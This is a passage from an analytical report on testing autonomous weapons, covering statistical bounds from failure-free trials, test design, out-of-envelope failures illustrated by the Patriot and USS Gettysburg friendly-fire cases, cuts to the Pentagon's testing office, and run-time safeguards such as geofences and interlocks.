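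The Department of Defense warns about unrealistic assumptions in simulation and overreliance on it. These warnings are more convincing than its claim elsewhere that simulation covers all operational conditions and edge cases, because a simulator contains only what somebody programmed into it. The enemy's behavior is especially hard to program. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) considers transferring simulation-based testing and other methods from civilian industries such as carmaking, and concludes that they still need validation in contested conditions, where an enemy interferes.

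DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested autonomous dogfighting first in simulation and then in flight. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, programs from eight teams fought simulated air battles, and the winning program, built by Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors could not provide.

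DARPA and the Air Force later put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and then flew nose-to-nose against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. According to DARPA's announcement of April 2024, the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Officials did not reveal who won.

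Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those 21 flights. This was a quick way to improve the agents, and it showed that people could test such software in a real aircraft without an accident. But the flights are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because they did not all test the same software. Even if they had, 21 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 13 per cent.

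### Covering the combinations

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. If each factor has four levels, such as four kinds of weather, five factors give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Fifteen factors give over a billion, and twenty give over a trillion.

Testers can manage with far fewer runs if they only need to cover every pair of levels. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four runs are enough to include every pair:

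| Run | Weather | Attacking drones | Radio signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | One | Quiet |
| 2 | Clear | Eight | Jammed |
| 3 | Fog | One | Jammed |
| 4 | Fog | Eight | Quiet |

The runs include fog with one drone and with eight, and with and without jamming. Every other level is likewise paired with each level of the other two factors. But no run combines fog, eight drones and jamming, so a weapon that can handle any two of these difficulties but not all three would pass every run.

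With five factors at four levels each, it takes at least 16 runs to cover every combination of levels for every pair of factors. There are ten pairs of factors, each with 16 combinations, which makes 160 combinations to cover. Each run covers ten of them, so 16 runs are enough only if no combination repeats. Mathematicians have found arrangements that achieve this. Any three factors, however, have 4³, or 64, combinations, and 16 runs can cover at most a quarter of them. Covering them all takes at least 64 runs.

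Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in ordinary software and found that one or two conditions triggered most of them, and none needed more than six. That is encouraging for a gun with hand-written rules, but testers cannot assume the same of a learned classifier, which may combine thousands of pixel values in ways that do not correspond to any factor on their list.

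A plan like the one in the table is a simple designed experiment, in which testers choose the runs so that each helps answer several questions. They can estimate the effect of jamming by comparing runs 2 and 3 with runs 1 and 4. Each pair contains one foggy run and one run with eight drones, so neither fog nor the number of drones alone can explain a difference between the pairs.

In each jammed run, either the weather or the number of objects is difficult, but not both, while in the quiet runs both are difficult or neither is. If the weapon does badly in runs 2 and 3, the jammed runs, the cause could be jamming or a strange interaction in which fog and large numbers are harmful separately but not together. For a radar, an engineer can probably rule out the interaction from physics. For a learned classifier, testers have less basis for ruling it out and need more runs to tell the two explanations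 apart.

US regulations require military testers to use statistical methods of this kind. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense also recommends that testers plan in stages, so that they can use early results to choose where to test next. It suggests Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new data. Testers could start from a simulator's prediction and revise it after each live trial. This reduces the number of trials needed if the simulator is good, but a bad simulator's errors stay in the estimate until enough live data outweigh them.

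### Searching for the boundary

Once testers know which conditions matter, they can look for the point at which the weapon stops meeting its standard. Suppose a simulated weapon works at radar noise level 0 and fails at level 100. A search program first tests it at level 50, then at 75 if it worked or 25 if it failed, and keeps halving the range. After seven runs, the program has narrowed the boundary to a range less than one unit wide. Testing every whole level in turn would take about 100 runs.

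When several conditions vary at once, the program builds a surrogate model, a quick approximation of the slower simulation. It uses the surrogate to pick conditions where the result looks borderline or especially uncertain, runs the full simulation there, and updates the surrogate with the result. Most runs then fall near the boundary rather than in conditions where the testers already know the answer.

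Halving the interval works only if more noise always makes the weapon perform worse. A learned classifier might instead fail in a narrow range of sun angles surrounded by conditions in which it does well, and a search along the outer boundary will miss this pocket. Random runs can help, but if the pocket makes up only 0.1 per cent of all conditions, testers need 2,995 of them for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

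In adversarial testing, people or programs play the enemy and look for ways to make the weapon fail. Every failure they find is evidence of a weakness. But the share of attempts that succeed doesn't estimate how often the weapon fails in normal use, because the testers picked hard cases. Even if the testers find nothing in two weeks, a well-funded enemy may find a weakness given two years. Porter and colleagues want testers to measure how quickly an adversary can find new weaknesses and how quickly the developers can respond to them. For a weapon that will face the same enemy for months, these measurements are probably more useful than a single pass or fail.

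### What a clean record supports

Even a weapon that passes every trial may have a considerable failure rate. Suppose it fails in a share p of trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then ask which failure rate would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

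n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the result is just over 298, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p, and showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

If a weapon completes 299 trials without a failure, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. They mean that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 299 trials at most one time in twenty, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 per cent. A military that buys many weapons can therefore expect to occasionally accept one with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more.

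If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total to support the same claim, and if two fail, they need 628. They also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get the results it wants. If an interceptor and its target together cost $100,000 (an invented price), 299 live trials would cost about $30 million and 2,995 would cost about $300 million.

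Dividing the trials among different conditions weakens what testers can claim about each one. If they spread 299 trials over the 16 runs of the pairwise plan, each run gets about 18. Eighteen trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of the 16 conditions, testers would need 16 × 299, or 4,784 trials. For all 1,024 combinations, they would need over 300,000.

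The overall failure rate of 1 per cent is correct for the mix of conditions in the test. But a weapon that fails 15 per cent of the time in one of 16 equally tested conditions, and never in the others, also has an overall rate of just under 1 per cent. If that one condition is fog with jamming, the weapon will fail 15 per cent of the time for a crew attacked in fog by an enemy with a jammer.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten trials on one afternoon share the same light, crew and radar calibration, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 299 trials then count as about 54 independent ones, which support a bound of about 5 per cent. Repeating a run in a simulation with no random element adds no information.

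The trial conditions must also represent the conditions of use, and each trial must give the weapon a chance to make the mistake being tested for. If no helicopter comes near the range in 299 trials, the testers learn how well the weapon stops drones but not how often it would shoot down a helicopter. Only trials with something in view that the weapon should not attack count towards an estimate of how often it makes unintended engagements.

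Finally, the system must stay the same. If developers change the classifier after trial 200, only the last 99 trials are direct evidence about the new version, and these support a bound of about 3 per cent. Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change, can help testers judge how much of the older evidence still applies.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent better than human drivers would take billions of miles, which the same fleet would need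 centuries to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

Weapons developers have the same problem with less data, because an army in peacetime cannot sample ordinary combat the way a car company can collect ordinary miles on public roads. But they may not need such low failure rates for every kind of mistake. A defensive gun that misses one missile in 100 may still be worth having. A 1 per cent rate of firing at civilian airliners would be far too high, and live tests cannot come close to demonstrating an acceptable rate. The case for the weapon then has to rest mainly on restrictions that keep airliners out of its reach, on checks of the design and on simulation.

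### The capacity to test in the United States

Testing on this scale needs skilled staff, good simulators and cooperation from developers. *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes recommendations on all three. CNAS found that technical measures of a component may not reflect how well the system performs in operations, so it recommends that developers, testers and operators keep revising the measures together. It also wants the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own.

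CNAS also recommends contracts that require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI in ways that are hard to test. Otherwise testers may not know that the AI is there. Porter and colleagues recount that the Pentagon's AI centre once asked weapons programmes to report whether they involved AI. None reported that they did, although the centre's own count was several hundred. CNAS would therefore identify difficult systems by their characteristics instead of relying on developers' own reports.

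It also proposes adapting test safety rules for uncrewed systems, since their crashes endanger fewer people than those of crewed aircraft. This could allow many more trials. The proposal makes good sense for flight tests without weapons, but rather less for live firing by a system that chooses its own targets.

In December 2025, GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow leading practice. Good product developers involve testers early, test repeatedly, keep detailed digital models of the product and gather feedback from users. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices.

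The Pentagon had meanwhile cut back the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which gives guidance on operational tests and reports independently on the results. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff, and told officials to end its contractor support within seven days.

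Hegseth explained his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). An internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the reorganization to save over $300 million a year. That November he made the argument more generally: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are also in danger, which defenders of long test programmes sometimes forget.

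Accounts of the size of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office differ because some start from authorised posts and others from people employed. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts and recovered from 30 to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that it employed 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. The land warfare section went from 19 posts to 4 and had only 5 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

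The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the drop was routine, because programmes finished testing, merged or ended. In other cases the office decided oversight was no longer necessary. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, and some of its staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid operational testing.

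Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. These employees have an interest in a larger office, and auditors have not confirmed that any faulty weapon reached troops. Still, an office with a third of its former posts seems unlikely to provide the same scrutiny, especially of autonomous weapons, which need more trials and more statistical expertise than older ones.

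In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, which they put at about 74 per cent of the office's staff and almost 80 per cent of its budget (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In their letter, they pointed out that the 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to fulfil its legal duties. They also complained that the department had still not provided an analysis to justify the reorganisation.

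Warren and Norcross also objected that the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its public website. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of where a weapon fails would help an enemy. But many of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries presumably have copies. Removing them mainly makes it harder for outsiders to check how thoroughly the military tests its weapons.

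The administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays a report from the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. As of late November 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 defence budget or defence authorisation act, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported.

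## How weapons fail outside tested conditions

A weapon can end up operating outside its tested conditions in two ways, which often occur separately. It may enter an out-of-envelope condition, in which circumstances fall outside one of its written limits. It may also receive an out-of-distribution input, which is sensor data unlike the data its developers used to build or train it.

### Familiar and unusual data

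The invented system that defends a base against small drones could meet all four combinations:

| | Familiar sensor data | Unusual sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope | A common quadcopter attacks on a clear day | An attacking drone has a shape that the training pictures lack |
| Outside the envelope | One of the base's own quadcopters flies home while the system is armed | A paraglider drifts into the zone |

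Testers know most about attacks by the common quadcopter, because they can easily stage them. The system will still fail occasionally. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector whose developers tune it for the highest overall score. The detector may do well on average but never learn to recognize one particular sign.

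The oddly shaped drone resembles another of their examples, a rare road sign that appears in only a few training pictures. The drone is within the operating envelope, so a commander may reasonably expect the system to cope, but the developers had little data on such cases to train it with. The paraglider is more like a Chinese road sign in front of a car built for Europe. The system may react unpredictably, but the crew or a detector could at least notice that the data are strange.

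The base's own quadcopter is the most dangerous of the four. The radar and camera correctly measure it as a drone under 25 kg, flying at 15 metres a second. It passes every check the system can make, and the crew sees an ordinary alert. Only the flight schedule shows that the system should not be armed. A detector for unusual data would not flag the quadcopter, because its readings are normal. More training pictures would not help either, since friendly and hostile drones of the same model look the same.

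### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

A classifier can also be very confident about something it has never encountered. Suppose a simple one separates drones from birds by speed alone. Its developers have recordings of birds at around 10 metres a second and drones at around 30, and training produces this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (v − 20) / 5

Here v is the speed, and the score is the estimated probability that the object is a drone. At 20 metres a second the score is 0.5, and at 30 it is 0.88. A helicopter at 60 metres a second scores 0.9997, so the classifier rates it as more likely to be a drone than the drones in its training data.

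Training only determined where to draw the line between birds and drones. The formula also scores speeds for which the developers had no data, and nothing in it can lower the score for a helicopter. Raising the threshold makes the problem worse. If the weapon fires only at scores above 0.95, it ignores a drone at 30 metres a second but still attacks the helicopter.

Real classifiers use far more measurements, and their confidence doesn't always rise with distance from the training data. But many have the same weakness, because their scores only compare the known classes with each other.

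### How conditions change

The most common change is probably in the mix of inputs. Engineers call this covariate shift when the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a drone should still be labelled a drone at night, but a model trained on daytime pictures may not recognise it. Hodge and colleagues list several causes, including rain or fog heavier than the designers expected, a camera that starts to blur, and two software modules that use different temperature scales. Training data may also have gaps because some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record. Weapons developers have this problem more than most, since few of them can record real attacks.

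New types of object, such as a weather balloon, cause a different problem because the correct label is not among those the model can assign. Changing the threshold can make the weapon hold fire more often, but it cannot make the model identify the object correctly.

An enemy can deliberately create conditions in which a weapon was not tested, by making targets look harmless or harmless objects look like targets. The enemy will repeat whatever deceptions work, whereas fog is no more likely to recur because it caused a failure. The share of trials in which a weapon was fooled is therefore a poor guide to how often it will be fooled in war.

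Weapons can also fail when they interact with other friendly systems, even if each works as designed. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Finally, small errors can build up if a system runs for longer than anyone tested it. Such a buildup caused a much worse failure on the same day.

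### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected crews to move often and run the system for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, crews mostly stayed in one place and defended it against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour.

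Once the radar had detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the range gate, a window in the sky where the object should appear next. It ignored everything outside this window. If the object appeared inside it, the computer confirmed the object as a Scud and continued tracking it.

The clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert this count for its calculation. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, and the computer could store only 24 bits. On GAO's figures, the error was about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. It grew for as long as the system ran, and the window moved away from the target:

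| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are approximate. They correspond to a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the figure of about 1,700 that GAO gives for a Scud.

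Patriot could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours, which implies 50 per cent after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The shift also grew with the speed of the target, so Patriot failed after fewer hours against faster targets. If the window had been the same size for a 1,500 mph aircraft, Patriot could have run for about 50 hours before it became unable to track one.

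The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, the Patriot project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long that was. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and they did not use the Israeli data to work out the limit. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

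Telling the crew in writing to restart the system every few hours would have prevented the failure without the new software, because restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Israeli data existed only because Israeli commanders attached external recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to do so because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

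The Patriot received familiar data but was operating outside the conditions its designers had assumed. The problem was its clock, so the system could fail even against an ordinary Scud. The Army ran an endurance test only after the attack. The Patriot had no learned components, so replacing machine learning with hand-written rules does not remove this kind of failure.

### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

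During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets and killed all three people aboard. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier.

The Patriots classified both jets as missiles. The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought they should have been tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The F/A-18 was apparently mistaken for a ballistic missile, judging by a 2005 report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.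 Two Patriot batteries made the same mistake about it, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the US investigation.

A correct identification signal would have saved the Tornado. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply to the battery's encrypted signal. The British board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the crew did not know about it.

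All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer. The board counted this as another contributory factor. The missing code may have made no difference in this case, since a complete power failure would presumably have stopped the aircraft from replying in either code.

The public summary of the F/A-18 investigation has no comparable detail about IFF. But the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

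The crew that fired on the Tornado followed their procedures. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their training focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. They also knew little about the surrounding air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

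The US investigation put more emphasis on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had acted within the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but it listed the rules themselves as one of the causes.

In the first case, the crew obeyed the rules and still killed two people. The soldiers who shot down the F/A-18 violated standard launch procedures, according to the US investigation, but its summary does not explain how. The military took more than 20 months to release the summary, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. So little is public about this second case that it is hard to tell whether better discipline would have prevented the shootdown.

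The Patriots' crews and software were better prepared for a heavy missile attack than for the conditions they met in Iraq. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skills in tracking other air traffic. The Defense Science Board thought the system's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

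Those numbers greatly affect how far a crew should trust an alert. Suppose the computer classifies one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, that produces about four false alerts alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alerts are friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, the same four errors would make up only about 0.4 per cent of alerts. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but trusting it without further checks is much more dangerous in the first.

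The public reports do not clearly show that either shootdown was outside a written limit. But the Tornado shootdown is a good example of data that looked familiar in conditions the designers had not planned for.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed just behind the other jet. A year later the Navy published a partly redacted 152-page investigation, which Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes in detail.

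The crew of the Gettysburg mistook two friendly jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired missiles and drones at the carrier group that night, and the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Several systems that could have corrected this were unreliable. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had worked only intermittently for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it sometimes displayed old data or failed to match a signal to a track. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

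The operators on duty did not know that the IFF was failing. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire.

Automation contributed to the accident, but a person decided to fire, and the published accounts do not describe an automatic engagement. Automated identification failed, and people relied on it because they believed it was working. The investigation blamed the commanding officer's decision, the equipment and the crew's proficiency, and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

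The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is misleading because it mentions only poor teamwork and a lack of joint training, and leaves out the IFF fault. The ship had indeed spent just seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown to correct problems in the ships' Aegis combat system.

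A larger accident followed in March 2026, when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, though their crews survived. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that Congressional Research Service data list all three as friendly-fire losses. Early accounts blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, though one US official said ground-based air defences might have played a part, according to Digi24's *Cum au fost doborâte cele trei avioane americane F-15, considerate invincibile*. Investigators do not appear to have published their findings, so it is too early to say whether automation contributed.

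### How rare conditions dominate the failure rate

A weapon may spend very little time outside its envelope and still have most of its failures there. Its overall failure rate is

P = (1 − q) × a + q × b

where q is the share of engagements outside the envelope, a is the failure rate inside and b is the failure rate outside. Suppose 2 per cent of engagements fall outside, half of those fail, and the system fails in only 0.1 per cent of engagements inside:

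P = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01098

The overall failure rate is about 1.1 per cent, 11 times the rate inside the operating envelope. The 2 per cent of engagements outside the envelope account for about 91 per cent of all failures.

Making the weapon more reliable inside its envelope therefore barely reduces the overall failure rate. If engineers cut the failure rate there by a factor of ten, to 0.01 per cent, the overall rate falls to about 1.0 per cent. If commanders instead halve the share of engagements outside the envelope, it falls to 0.6 per cent. At these failure rates, engagements outside the envelope cause more than half of all failures if they make up more than about one in 500 engagements.

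Testers can estimate the failure rate inside the envelope, though showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Those trials don't help them estimate the share of engagements that fall outside the envelope or the failure rate there. The share depends on the war and the enemy, so it can change without any change to the weapon. If it rises to 20 per cent, the overall failure rate rises to about 10 per cent. The failure rate outside the envelope depends partly on whether the weapon or its crew detects the problem in time.

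### The same error in every unit

An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force.

Suppose a military has 100 identical weapons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. On average, one weapon fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in a million. If the failures instead come from a fault that all 100 share, and the condition that triggers it occurs on 1 per cent of days, all 100 fail on those days. The average is still one failure per day, but the military loses its whole force about three or four times a year.

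Shared faults also make backups less useful. If four batteries defend a city and each independently misses 10 per cent of missiles, only one missile in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss for the same reason, one in ten gets through.

The second battery that misidentified the F/A-18 in 2003 did not provide a check on the first, and the public summary does not explain why. Dhahran had six Patriot batteries, and any with the same software and running time would have had the same clock error. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem on the Gettysburg was "not just a cruiser issue".

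Human crews make correlated mistakes too, especially if they have the same training and rules. But people usually differ more than copies of a program do, and one of them may hesitate. The advantage of identical machines is that engineers can correct a fault in all of them with one change, though they still have to deliver it in time. At Dhahran, the corrected software arrived ten days after its release.

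### Whether testing can prevent such accidents

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a CNAS report by Paul Scharre, argues that militaries cannot eliminate these accidents through testing. Scharre led the group that drafted the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. His report builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in a system if its parts interact in ways nobody foresees and failures spread faster than people can respond.

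Scharre thinks that testing can find many faults in autonomous weapons, but that some will appear only in use. The software is complex, and it interacts with surroundings that the designers do not control and with an enemy who looks for weaknesses, so testing cannot cover every interaction. A soldier who sees that something has gone wrong can stop, whereas an autonomous weapon may continue until someone regains control or it runs out of ammunition. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider how much damage a weapon could do before anyone can stop it, as well as how likely it is to fail.

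Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers of advanced systems cannot rely on statistical sampling, because nobody knows how often each combination of conditions will occur in use, even when no enemy is involved.

But they make an exception for systems that compare a few measurements with fixed thresholds, as anti-lock brakes do. Existing test methods work well for these. They also point out that militaries already rely on engineering analysis to accept explosives whose risk of a catastrophic accident is far too low to measure by testing. If this is right, Scharre's argument is strongest for complicated weapons with wide envelopes and much weaker for a gun that attacks fast objects close to a ship.

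Defenders of narrow systems can also point to their service record. Navies have used close-in guns for over four decades. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the US Army said that Patriots had destroyed all nine of the ballistic missiles they engaged in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of those missiles did any damage. In his preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Scharre recommends that the military learn from its decades of experience with such systems.

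Military claims about the record need some checking. After the 1991 war, the Patriot's project manager said it had succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. Even nine successes out of nine are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent, by the same calculation that testers use for trials with no failures.

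How safe the Patriot appears also depends on whether its errors are counted per sortie or per enemy missile engaged. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a seemingly low rate of about one in 20,000, but it engaged only nine enemy missiles. Military planners might accept two friendly aircraft lost for nine missiles engaged if the missiles would have killed hundreds of people, but that ratio is hardly evidence that the Patriot could reliably distinguish friends from enemies.

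Years in service are a poor measure of a ship gun's safety. A gun can make an unintended engagement only if something it should not attack comes within range while the gun is in automatic mode, and crews try to prevent that. Four decades with few such accidents would be good evidence that the combination of the gun and its restrictions works. They would be much weaker evidence that the gun can recognise a friendly aircraft, and weaker still about a learned classifier that searches a wide area for vehicles.

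Scharre is probably right that no amount of testing will eliminate these accidents. But the Patriot and Gettysburg cases fit his theory less well than they first seem to, because people had already seen important parts of the problem. Israeli crews had measured the shift in the Patriot's window, military exercises had exposed the poor IFF, and the Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. Better use of those warnings could have saved lives without more testing. Scharre could reply that large organisations often lose such warnings, and that a crew with a minute to decide cannot make up for the loss. That seems fair, and it is a good reason to keep envelopes narrow even for weapons that have tested well.

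## Detecting the edge of the envelope during use

A narrow envelope protects people only if the weapon or its crew detects in time that conditions have gone outside it. A run-time monitor is a component that checks for this during use and, when it detects a problem, restricts the weapon or hands control to a person. It can measure some conditions directly, such as the time since the crew armed the weapon, but can only estimate others, such as whether the object in the camera image resembles anything in the training data.

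### Limits that instruments can check

A geofence is a geographic boundary on a digital map. The weapon repeatedly compares its position with the boundary and turns back before reaching it, leaving enough room to turn. Suppose a loitering munition flies at 50 metres a second and takes two seconds to react. It covers 100 metres in that time. If it then banks at 45 degrees, it travels about another 255 metres towards the boundary before flying parallel to it. If its position estimate may also be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor must act at least 405 metres inside the boundary.

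A geofence fails if the weapon's estimate of its own position is wrong. An enemy can jam the signals from navigation satellites or transmit false ones. False signals are worse because the weapon may cross the boundary while its computer still places it inside. Receivers can also lose satellite signals without enemy interference. According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, an F-16 lost satellite tracking data shortly after take-off on a night training flight in December 2020. The pilot, who died in the crash, had tried to realign his navigation system in the air.

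A weapon without satellite signals can estimate its position by adding up its own movements, but the error grows over time. If the error grows by 20 metres a minute, it reaches 600 metres after half an hour, and the weapon then has to turn back about a kilometre before the boundary.

A time-out disarms the weapon a set time after a person last armed it. It doesn't need a very accurate clock. The Patriot's clock at Dhahran was off by a third of a second after 100 hours, an error that ruined its tracking but would hardly affect a 30-minute limit. A stopped clock is more serious because the weapon would stay armed. To guard against this, designers can add a separate timer that cuts power to the firing circuit unless the main computer keeps sending it a signal. Time-outs achieve little if the crew re-arms the weapon out of habit without checking the airspace again.

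An interlock blocks firing unless certain conditions hold, for example that the weapon is inside its area and the radar has passed a self-test. Designers usually treat a broken sensor as "condition not met", so that a fault prevents firing instead of allowing it. As a result, the interlock sometimes blocks a shot even though every condition holds. If an interlock has five conditions and each wrongly reads "not met" 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it blocks 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent, of valid shots.

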